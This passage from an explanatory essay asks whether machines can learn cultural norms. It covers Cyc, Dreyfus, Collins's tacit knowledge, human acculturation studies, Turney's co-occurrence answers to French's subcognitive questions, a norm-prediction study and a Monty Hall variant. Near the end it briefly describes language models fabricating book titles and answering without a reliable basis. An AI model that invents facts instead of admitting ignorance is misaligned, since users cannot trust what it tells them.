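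The rules needed for taarof multiply quickly. A sensible first rule is "decline the first offer of tea". But a chief executive who declines a drink that an employee has brought to a meeting could look disrespectful, so the rule becomes "decline the first offer, unless declining would look disrespectful". The machine then needs a rule for what looks disrespectful. That rule will have to account for rank, and probably for age, who else is in the room, how well the two people know each other and whether the tea is already poured, and several of these factors require further judgment.

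Dreyfus's regress argument doesn't prove that cultural knowledge can't be designed in advance, because of Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. A computer doesn't have to interpret its lowest-level instructions. They cause its circuits to switch, and the regress stops there. A program could in principle have a response ready for every situation without anything resembling an understanding of rules. Dreyfus's argument survives only as a prediction about labour, since the designers have to foresee the situations, and every exception they write down will bring more exceptions to mind.

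Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch offered a way to identify the conduct that will cause this trouble. They distinguished "mimeomorphic" actions, which a person can repeat by repeating a movement, from "polimorphic" actions, in which the movement has to vary with the social setting. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives a salute as an example of the first and a greeting as an example of the second. A soldier can salute the same way every time, but a man who greeted his wife, his bank manager and a mourner at a funeral with the same words and gestures would strike at least one of them as joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

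On this account, machines do well at games because the rules are fixed and the social setting doesn't alter them. A machine could also learn the drill for saluting from a manual. Greetings are harder because members of a society can tell which variation fits, but may not be able to say how they know. This doesn't prove that nobody could overcome the difficulty. The variations in how people greet each other are not infinite for practical purposes, and a sufficiently patient team might write down enough of them, though the only way to find out is to try.

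### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. They first planned to encode 400 sample encyclopedia articles. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) calls Cyc the largest and most important project of its kind.

The team soon concluded that they should write down what the articles left out. Encyclopedias don't mention that people have to be awake to eat, or that you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, noted that telling anyone such things would be confusing or insulting, yet a reader who didn't know them could make little sense of the text. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant,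 but anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell at once.

Lenat rejected having the computer learn from text at the start, because a program couldn't learn by reading until it could understand the text, and it couldn't understand the text without already knowing a great deal. He hoped to get around this by writing about a million statements by hand, so that the machine could begin collecting the rest itself in the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and Shepherd started work "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try".

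Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how a statement was added to Cyc. A member of the team took a random piece of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", it would refer to the barn. The team member noted that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then made the first statement as broad as possible while keeping it generally true, perhaps "animals have heads". They also noted that a horse normally has just one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. They then translated all this into a logical language and checked it against what Cyc already contained.

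By 1995 the project had taken about a hundred person-years and produced roughly a million hand-written statements about some 100,000 concepts. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the cost at 200 million dollars. Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years comes to 3,000 person-years, and Cyc used two-thirds of that. Hiring more people would not have helped much, since Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to continue the work, found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

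Cyc's design partly answers Dreyfus. Nearly all its statements are true only by default, and exceptions can override them. For example, teachers usually spend much of the day sitting down, but gym teachers don't, unless one is recovering from an operation. When two arguments conflict, the system generally uses the more specific one. The team also assigned each statement to one or more contexts, some of them social, such as a wedding, a business meeting or an office. One of Lenat's examples is the rule of manners that people talking in a car need not make eye contact while one of them is driving. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and Lenat and Marcus mention cultures among the kinds of context it can represent.

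In principle, someone could have given Cyc a context for Iranian hospitality and filled it with rules about tea. The machine would still have had to work out from the situation that this context applied. The people who write a context must also leave almost everything out. Lenat and Marcus say that one could state endless facts about a single car accident, down to the position of each blade of grass. A writer who has grown up among people knows without thinking which details matter, but a machine has to rely on the writer having thought to include them. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue, because its writers had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts but hadn't thought to add that statues don't survive melting.

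Cyc also had to use its stored knowledge quickly. Its most general method of reasoning was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the team eventually switched it off. They relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised methods, some of which they built by asking human experts how they reached the answer so fast. Acting competently in a culture also requires speed, since a guest offered a tray of tea has only a second or two to respond.

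Cyc did not become able to educate itself in the 1990s or later. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its makers had declared it ready for practical use, and companies did pay for it. But other researchers made little use of it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that one reason may be that the system was closed. Liu concludes that it failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and perhaps never will. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment" but said he had never managed to use it himself.

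Cyc's creator, Lenat, and his co-author Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that its knowledge was deep and broad but often not deep and broad enough, that it was often too slow, and that it handled ordinary language less well than ChatGPT did. They thought its strength was that it could show every step of its reasoning, which the chatbots of the time could not do reliably, and they proposed combining the two. They suggested, for example, that a language model could draft new entries for Cyc. They had tried this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by asking it to translate an English question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3 mistakenly made the date, rather than the person, the thing that touched the object. They still thought that correcting such drafts might take less work than starting from the English. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that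 getting machines to represent and reason about common sense remains a necessary goal, whatever becomes of Cyc.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from Cyc. It was one project with one design, and Cycorp published little about what the system could and couldn't do, so outsiders have had to judge it mainly by what it didn't lead to. Cyc also aimed mostly at knowledge that people everywhere share, such as the fact that a horse has one head, and its history contains no direct test of whether hand-written rules could handle taarof. But shared knowledge is probably easier to write down, since any member of the team could check it against their own experience. If 2,000 person-years left that knowledge incomplete, the prospects for writing down even one country's customs in full, and keeping them up to date, look poor.

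### Designing, transcribing and training

Cyc also shows an ambiguity in the claim that nobody can design cultural knowledge. The people who wrote its rules recorded what they had learned growing up in a culture, rather than working the rules out from first principles.

Cultural knowledge almost certainly cannot be designed in advance if designing it means deriving a culture's customs by reasoning, without consulting anyone who knows them. No theorem is needed to show this, since nobody could work out by logic alone that an Iranian guest should refuse the first offer.

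If designing includes having members of a culture write down what they know, then the claim that cultural knowledge can't be designed in advance is a well-supported generalisation from experience. Much of the knowledge is tacit, so people can't write it down. Lenat and Marcus themselves doubted that plain English could convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Cyc's developers got round part of the problem by searching texts for what the writers had assumed, but the work was slow and they never finished it. None of this proves that a larger or cleverer effort would fail. But Edmonds and Gershenson need only the weaker conclusion that any practical machine will have to get most of its cultural knowledge in some other way, which seems secure.

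Language models fit this conclusion. Their developers write a training program and choose the text, but training sets the weights, and nobody could say which weights hold the rule about tea. The small program that fills in the halting table is similar, since people designed the procedure and the procedure produced the contents. Unlike that program, a language model has no guarantee that its errors will eventually stop. Edmonds and Gershenson correctly predicted in 2012 that artificial systems would rely more on learning and less on directly programmed solutions as problems grew more complex. A language model that behaved perfectly in Isfahan would not be a counterexample to their claim about design, because training would have produced its knowledge of the culture.

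Designers still write rules, but the rules no longer have to spell out the cultural knowledge needed to follow them. In the Finnish imitation game, the researchers asked the model to chat casually, and they didn't have to define "casually" or add rules for when a young Finn would or wouldn't be casual. The model could apply the instruction using what it had already learned from text.

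## How long people take to learn a culture, and whether that binds machines

Edmonds and Gershenson say that a machine would need a "considerable period of acculturation", but they don't say how long. Edmonds's earlier comparison with an immigrant suggests decades. In studies that timed parts of the process in people, the results range from one demonstration for a simple rule to about thirty years for the last refinements of grammar. Whether any of these times applies to a machine depends on why people need them.

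### What children learn early

Three-year-olds can infer a rule from a single example. In an experiment described in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, they watched someone perform an arbitrary action with an unfamiliar object, then protested when another person did something different with it. Between the ages of three and five, children learn to distinguish what people ought to do from what they merely tend to do, according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Children also teach each other rules. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) taught a new game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Children in all eight often intervened when they saw a peer break the rules, though how they did so varied by society.

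A community's own customs take longer to learn. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) studies two Congolese villages where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. A BaYaka who has food must share it with anyone who asks, whereas Bandongo families treat goods as private and keep track of debts. Dealings between the two groups follow further rules. For instance, a BaYaka man who hunts for a Bandongo receives the animal's head, tail and guts, and a gift agreed beforehand.

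The researchers let 179 children and adults choose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an unnamed person, who belonged either to their own group or to the other. They expected children to begin choosing as adults do at a later age when the recipient came from the other group, because exchange between the groups becomes common only in adolescence. But children acquired both norms in middle childhood, so they seem to have learned how to treat the other group largely before they had much exchange with it. Choosing whether to share sweets is a much easier test than settling a debt.

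Older children can adjust to a new place within an hour. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, showed 99 Boston children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of an invented neighbourhood. Some saw residents cleaning up graffiti, for example, and others saw them spraying it. The children inferred behaviour that the slides had not shown, and those inferences predicted how generously they treated a child from that neighbourhood. They could learn so much from a few pictures because they already knew what graffiti usually indicates about a street. Their quick adjustment depended on nine or more years of earlier learning, much as a model's response to a short prompt depends on its pretraining.

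### Migrants and the age of arrival

Migrants arrive at every age, so they can help show whether people who start later learn a culture more slowly. In a ten-year study of 75 Japanese students who had lived in the United States, Minoura (1992) concluded that children absorb a culture's rules for dealing with people mainly between the ages of nine and fifteen, and mainly from peers outside the family. *Kikokushijo and Coming Home* (Perez, 2016) defends this view but also reports a contrary study by Omori. Omori found that twenty students who had been abroad at roughly those ages mostly settled back into Japan with little difficulty, and credited what they had learned at home and in elementary school before the age of nine.

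Minoura's participants were all of similar age when she interviewed them, so those who had arrived younger had usually also stayed longer. Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, separated age at arrival from length of stay by surveying 232 adults who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver between the ages of 1 and 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. The questionnaire asked, among other things, whether they enjoyed typical North American jokes. Identification with Canadian culture rose with each year of residence among people who had arrived before the age of about fourteen and a half, but not among those who had arrived later.

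A later online survey of 569 immigrants to the United States did not find this apparent deadline. Acculturation fell with age at arrival and rose with years of residence, with no special window around age fourteen. Cheung and his co-authors also point out that people who arrive young take part in the culture differently, by going to elementary school and playing team sports. Their questionnaire measured how far people identified with Canada, not whether Canadians found their conduct acceptable, and people can behave acceptably without identifying with the country.

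### Thirty years of grammar

Grammar is easier to measure than manners. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, analysed the answers of 669,498 people to an online English quiz. Native speakers did most of their learning in the first ten to twenty years and kept improving until about thirty, though the later gains were too small to notice in conversation. Adults who start a new language do better than children in the first months, and children take years to overtake them.

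To find out how learning ability changes with age, the researchers fitted a formula:

proficiency at age *t* = 1 − exp(−∫ *E* · *r* d*t*), summed from the age of first exposure to age *t*

Here *E* stands for how much English the learner gets and *r* for how fast a person of that age learns from it. Suppose, for illustration, that *E* times *r* is 0.2 a year. After ten years the learner still has 14% of the distance to go, and after twenty years 2%. Halving either *E* or *r* doubles the time. In the best-fitting model, *r* is constant until the age of 17.4 and then falls. Because learning takes so long, people had to start by ten or twelve to get close to a native level before *r* began to fall.

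The formula's weakness is that it gives each type of learner one value of *E* for life. If people hear or read less English after they leave school, the formula treats that as a drop in their ability to learn. van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) raised a similar objection in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*. They fitted each type of learner separately and found a sudden break, at about nineteen, only among people who had started late or learned outside an English-speaking country. They attributed it to schooling and living circumstances. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, used a larger sample and a more flexible curve and again placed the drop at about eighteen. Their result makes it less likely that the original formula produced the drop, but they accept that education may still confound it. The cause matters more here than the exact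 age, because a machine could be held back by too little English but not by a change in the teenage brain.

The time needed also depends on which natives set the standard. The native speakers tested for *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* had spent 15.9 years in education on average, and their normal range on one grammar test was 89 to 100. In an earlier sample that was closer to the British population, with 13.7 years of education, the range was 83 to 100. A learner who scored 85 would count as native-like by the standard of the earlier sample, but not by that of the more educated one.

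### Children who grew up alone

*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* explains that ordinary children are all exposed to a language from birth, so researchers can't use them to test whether a first language has to be learned early. Eric Lenneberg, who developed the idea of a critical period in the 1960s, therefore relied mostly on evidence from deaf children, feral children and children with serious cognitive impairments, according to *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*.

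A young physician, Jean Itard, spent about five years teaching the Wild Boy of Aveyron, the feral child whom Edmonds cited. The boy learned to recognise some written words and follow simple requests, but he never learned to speak. Besides language, he had gone without affection and probably enough food. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel, who examined him, believed that he had been mentally disabled from the start, which might also explain why someone had abandoned him. His case suggests that several years of devoted teaching may not make up for a childhood without people, but it cannot show how much of a childhood a learner needs.

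Deaf children whose parents don't sign are better evidence, since many of them have a family's care and lack only a language they can perceive, but they too are evidence about human brains. A language model before pretraining has had even less contact with people than the boy had, yet it then learns to produce fluent language.

### Why people take years

People take a long time to learn a culture partly because they can follow only one conversation at a time. Some linguists think this explains much of the difficulty adult migrants have, since many live or work among speakers of their first language and hear less of the new one, often from people who are still learning it themselves. A machine can process many texts or conversations at once.

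Another possible reason is that the brain matures slowly and becomes less adaptable with age. A language model does not mature in this way. Its weights usually change less as pretraining goes on, but only because developers reduce the size of the adjustments, and they can increase it again. Slow development might even help children. One explanation Hartshorne and colleagues list for children's advantage is that a limited mind is less easily distracted by irrelevant detail. If that is right, a machine might benefit from starting with simple material, but it would not have to spend years on it.

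People also have to wait for occasions to learn a norm. Perez retells the story of Sawako, a Japanese girl who moved to the United States at seven, returned at thirteen, and moved to Canada at fifteen. Japanese children begin to learn honorific speech towards the end of elementary school and start using it in earnest in junior high school clubs, where they are expected to defer to older members. Sawako was abroad when her peers began learning it, and she spent much of her time back in Japan playing the piano. When she entered university in Kobe, older students complained about the "stuck-up first-year kid" who did not use honorifics.

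Waiting is the only one of the three that could delay a machine, and only partly. A large collection of text describes more funerals, weddings and awkward first days at work than anyone could attend. A machine learning inside a culture could also run as copies in many households and combine what they learned. But some lessons come only to people in a particular position, which a machine would not gain by spending more time there. For example, older club members correct a thirteen-year-old because she is their junior, and they may not bother to correct a program.

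### A child's words and a model's

For *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995), Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 families for an hour a month until the children were three. At the rates they found, a child would hear 3.2 million words a year in the poorest families and 11.2 million in professional families. Other researchers dispute the low figure because it leaves out talk that children overhear. Extending these rates to age ten is crude, since schoolchildren also read and listen to teachers, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

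The companies with the strongest models rarely publish how much text they use, but Meta did in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four tokens to every three English words, that is nearly 12 trillion words. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of processor time on up to 16,000 processors, or at least 80 days.

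| Learner | Words of input | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Child at the lowest rate, to age ten | about 32 million | 10 years |
| Child at the highest rate, to age ten | about 112 million | 10 years |
| Largest Llama 3 model, in pretraining | about 12 trillion | about 80 days or more |

The model therefore received between 100,000 and 370,000 times as many words as the child, in about a fortieth of the time. In 2025, Alibaba reported using more than twice as much text, about 36 trillion tokens, to train its Qwen3 models. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need almost 90,000 years to read Llama 3's training text. Training took only months because, for most of it, each adjustment of the model's weights used about 16 million tokens at once, slightly more than the most talked-to children in Hart and Risley's study heard in a year.

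Children evidently learn more from each word. They may start with better ways of learning, and they also see faces, handle objects and get answers when they speak, which a word count leaves out. So the comparison somewhat supports Edmonds and Gershenson's belief that company matters. It doesn't show that company is indispensable, because a learner that gets less from each word may make up for it with more words.

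A model can make up for this only where people have written about the culture. Many people have written about American dinner invitations, but hardly anyone has written about who gets an animal's guts in a village on the Motaba river, and BaYaka adults mostly say they learned to share by watching and imitating. A model might still manage with little text about such a place if what it had learned about other communities carried over, as it did for the Boston children. If it didn't carry over, the model would lack the material it needed, and training longer on the same text would not help.

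The human figures don't set a minimum for machines. People take thirty years to perfect their grammar with human ears, human brains and one life's worth of conversation, while language models become fluent in a few months under very different conditions. But the speed of pretraining doesn't prove that a model has learned everything a child learns in ten years. "Considerable" makes more sense as a description of the amount and kind of experience a learner needs than as a number of years.

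## Whether reading can replace living among people

Edmonds and Gershenson argue that a machine has to learn a culture by taking part in it. Language models learn mostly by reading what participants wrote. Long before such models existed, researchers were debating whether reading could be enough, and an early dispute was about made-up names for breakfast cereals.

### Questions that seem to require a human life

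French (1990) argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that a judge could always unmask a machine that had not experienced the world as people do. The judge would ask what French called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly just after seeing "bread".

One of French's questions asks how plausible "Flugblogs" would be, from 0 to 10, as Kellogg's name for a new cereal. Most people would find it a terrible name for food because it reminds them of "ugly", "blob" and "bog". Another question asks for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people remember that children hide in piles of them, and French suggested a rating of about 4.

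Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people fifty to a hundred such questions and averages their ratings. She then asks both candidates the same questions and identifies the one whose ratings are further from the averages as the machine. Programmers could not prepare by storing people's ratings, because a judge could always invent new words. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as people have could pass. He thought this made the Turing test too narrow, like a test of flight that only a seagull could pass.

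"Experience" here covers both having a body and having a culture. French pointed out that a person with eyes on their knees would have different associations with bicycles and crowded hallways. But another of his questions, about "Flugly" as the surname of an accountant in a film with the comedian W. C. Fields, depends on culture rather than the body. Only cultural experience is relevant to Edmonds and Gershenson's premise, but most people know W. C. Fields from watching films, which is closer to reading than to taking part in a culture.

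### Counting words on 350 million pages

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed that the test was too narrow but denied that a machine would need to have lived. Turney took sample questions from French's *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) and answered them with a statistic called pointwise mutual information. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

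PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [ *p*(*a* and *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ]

If the words are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The logarithm and *p*(*a*) don't affect the order when ranking several candidates *b* against the same word *a*, so each candidate can be scored by the share of pages containing *b* that also have *a* close by. Turney got the page counts from AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English pages, and usually counted two words as close if they were within ten words of each other.

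A program designed to find synonyms chose the right one on 74% of 80 questions from an English test for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

One of French's questions asks for ratings from 1 to 10 of three things as musical instruments. Turney decided in advance to convert the lowest share to 1 and the highest to 10, and to scale the third in proportion.

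| Item | Pages with the phrase | Pages that also have "musical instruments" nearby | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana peels | 2,998 | 1 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Radios | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 0.12% | 4 |
| Coconut shells | 1,880 | 5 | 0.27% | 10 |

An informal survey suggested that people would rank them the same way. The program's answers also matched French's view that Flugly is a poor name for a glamorous actress, a better one for an accountant and an excellent one for a teddy bear.

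The results were fragile, though. The top rating for coconut shells was based on only five pages. For Flugly, Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu", and the only match for the actress was a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. The program found no evidence for rating the smells of a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor, so it gave both the default score of 5. Turney also had to turn each question into a search himself. He allowed himself one attempt at each, so that he couldn't keep adjusting the search until the answer looked human.

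Turney's method did badly on new questions. French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, asked 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things, and the students thought them most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. Turney's method put slimeballs last. When it rated twenty first names for a father and then for a mother, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, and "John" came top in both. Pages that mention fathers tend to mention mothers too, so the method could not distinguish a father's name from a mother's.

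French and Labiouse also objected that, even with a much better program, the judge could try her questions on it beforehand and keep only the ones it got wrong. The test would then be extremely hard to pass, but the result would no longer show that the program failed because it had not lived a human life. A judge could probably expose a Canadian posing as an American in the same way.

French and Labiouse's most interesting example is rating a banana split as medicine. The two terms rarely appear together in print, but people can judge the idea because they remember getting ice cream after having their tonsils out. Yet this connection was available in text, since French and Labiouse wrote it down to make their point and many other people have written about ice cream and tonsils. Turney's program did not find it because it counted only each word's direct neighbours.

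### From counting pairs to predicting passages

Pretraining applies Turney's principle to whole passages, so a language model can connect banana splits with medicine through tonsils. It can also learn that "John" is associated with "father", because a passage about John and his children continues differently from one about Mary and hers.

People wrote much of the training text while dealing with one another, sometimes to point out another writer's rudeness. A model can therefore learn from corrections other people received, much as Alain came to understand his host's invitation by listening to other Iranians.

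Models now do well with invented words. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a model made up words whose sounds suited their meanings. Speakers of different languages could partly understand them, and models were much better than people at guessing the meanings. French's explanation of why machines would fail, that they could not pick up what sounds suggest to people, therefore looks wrong. His judge might still catch such a model because it is too good at the task.

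He was closer to the truth about bodies. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that models could learn about emotion from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was impoverished. Part of that gap remains. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, this time with 21 models, and finds that the models consistently tie abstract concepts to experience differently from people. Knowing how a third helping of rice feels to the person eating it probably helps a host, but most rules about offering and declining concern what people say and do, which they also write about.

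French later softened his position. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, French (2012) imagined a machine with recordings of everything a person had seen, heard, said and read, and similar records for millions of others. He thought it not so far-fetched that the machine could build a network of associations similar enough to the person's to pass the test. Researchers had already recorded about 85% of one infant's waking life up to the age of three.

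In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (December 2012), French nevertheless predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because a judge could always find some odd fact about human bodies to ask about. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that a model has since passed a version of the test in which some judges asked what warmth feels like. French recommended giving up imitation as a goal. A machine could admit that it had never fallen off a bicycle and still be good company, just as an unmarried priest can advise couples after a lifetime of talking to married people.

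The priest is a good example of someone who is competent without being able to pass as something he isn't. He is a weaker example of learning by reading, because he grew up in a family and the couples he talks to can tell him when he has misunderstood marriage.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The best evidence that reading conveys unwritten norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, reading and spitting, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. The participants, who also numbered 555, were Americans recruited online, and each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked each AI model, five times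 per scenario, to estimate the average American rating.

Estimates from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R²). They were off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, released later that year, accounted for 91% of the variation, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 98% of the participants, or 96% when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' ratings.

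The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the participants rate a behaviour 3 and half rate it 7. Every participant is two points from the average of 5, and a model that answers 5 has no error, although no participant gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgement of appropriateness is largely an estimate of what others think. This defence is reasonable, but they agree that a future study should give people the same prediction task. Even without the comparison, an average error of less than one point on a ten-point scale is impressive.

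The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People gave kissing at the movies an average rating of 4.57, while the models' estimates ranged from about 6.1 to 7.5. People were fairly tolerant of mumbling there, rating it 4.00, but no model estimated more than 2. Three of the four models greatly underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church. Strimling and colleagues speculate that the models' estimates for kissing came from films and novels, and that the models did not account for mumbling being the considerate way to talk in a cinema or for churchgoers reading hymns and scripture together. If they are right about the kissing, romantic fiction tends to leave out what it is like to sit behind such a couple, which people can learn by going to the cinema.

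Acting well takes more than estimating an average. Each scenario specified the behaviour and the situation, whereas a guest has to recognise the situation and think of something to do. The guest must also satisfy the people in the room, who may differ from the average. If half of a country's hosts want a guest to accept tea and half want a refusal, knowing the average does not help with a particular host. A model that can state a norm may also still break it. The study covered only the United States, which people have written about in great detail, and it warns that models may do worse with other societies.

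### Why learning from the internet may not be socialisation

Collins, the sociologist who developed the idea of collective tacit knowledge, has made the most thorough case that reading is not enough. He holds that someone who spends long enough talking with a group can come to understand its work as well as its members do without doing that work, at least as measured by an imitation game. He is not a physicist, but after decades among scientists who study gravitational waves, he twice passed as one of them in such games.

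Collins (2024) objects to where and how models encounter language. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* divides human socialisation into three stages. In the family, a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral ideas. School adds written language and more specialised knowledge, and a profession then adds its own language and skills. A language model skips the first stage and starts partway through the second, with writing.

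Collins thinks the family matters because it limits what a child encounters. The same few people call the same object a rattle every day, and he speculates that children get their first idea of truth from this consistency. A model is trained on everybody's opinions at once. Cranks can attract large audiences online, so how often a claim appears is a poor guide to its standing among people who know the subject. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and is raised only on the whole internet. He thinks this child would form no stable picture of the world either, even with a human brain and full consciousness.

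Collins adds that developers have had to supply some of the missing upbringing afterwards. They pay people to compare a model's answers and to label offensive text, and a firm in Kenya did some of this work for ChatGPT. These people learned what is offensive by growing up among other people. Collins calls the process retrospective socialisation, and if he is right, a model's good manners do not show that reading alone can teach manners.

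All the models that Strimling and colleagues tested had been trained on human judgements after pretraining, which is a serious problem for their conclusion that the models' success shows what statistical learning from language alone can achieve. The researchers could not tell how much each stage had contributed. Testing a model on the same 555 scenarios straight after pretraining, and again after the later training, would help to separate the two effects.

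The same results also count against Collins's argument that models cannot distinguish ordinary opinion from that of cranks on the internet. If that were true, models should be bad at predicting the average American, but they are very good at it. Developers also filter the training text and give some sources more weight than others, so it is less haphazard than what the imaginary newborn reads.

Collins also blames models' lack of an upbringing for their habit of making things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One didn't exist, as far as he could tell, and two had titles altered from other people's books. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), a statement about a later paper by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues, describes a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is any reliable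 basis for an answer. The researchers think people learn at home and in the classroom when to admit that they don't know. They may be right, but training that rewards a lucky guess more than an honest "I don't know" could produce the same habit.

### A paper that physicists chose to ignore

Collins's best evidence that some knowledge is not written down comes from expert communities. He once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, which uses laser light in airless tubes. One of them said the paper was professionally done, but they all decided not to study it further, and Collins asked why.

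Collins and Thorne list eight reasons, seven from the physicists and one from Collins. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal and had not seen similar work by him. He had few scientific achievements, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. Something about the style was off, and the paper looked like another attack on relativity, a cause the field had abandoned long ago. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention. He and Thorne regard this as collective tacit knowledge, which physicists pick up mainly by talking within small, trusting groups that no language model belongs to.

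Some of these reasons seem easy for a well-read model to find. It could check the author's record and count how often the journal's authors cite each other. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but point out that a rule against anything unusual would also exclude every radical discovery. Physicists considered an equally unlikely claim by Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, because he had earned their respect. Collins and Thorne explain convincingly how physicists make such judgements, but they don't show that a model would make them badly, since they do not report asking one to assess the paper.

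Knowledge can also be missing from the written record only for a time. When scientists first tried to build a certain type of gas laser from circuit diagrams, they naturally put its heavy capacitor (a part that stores electric charge) on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser. This worked because it kept a connecting wire short, though not all of them knew that the wire's length mattered. Once the explanation became widely known, people could learn it by reading. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational tacit knowledge.

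Collective tacit knowledge should be harder to learn from text, because what counts as right depends on the community's current practice. But people's writing can contain traces of rules they cannot state. Hardly anyone could write down the rules behind all 555 of the American scenarios, yet the models recovered most of the pattern. For many customs, therefore, a bigger obstacle than tacitness may be a lack of available text, because the people concerned keep their conversations private, like the physicists, or write very little, like the BaYaka.

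### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested models directly, using a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because box A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, which leaves box B with a two-in-three chance.

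In 2023, the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching doors, even though the contestant could see through them. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think the models had picked up the answer from online discussions of Fraser's puzzle, unless a developer had put it in by hand. They therefore invented a version that nobody had discussed, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game.

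In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave the puzzle to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse but said it changed nothing. Of the 14 people who replied, they excluded two who gave no explanation and two who got caught up in disputing the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A survivor who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

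This striking contrast comes from a small experiment in which the conditions were not equal. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human participants, who then had good reason to look for a twist when they heard it again. The panel also included several versions of the same companies' models, so its results amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

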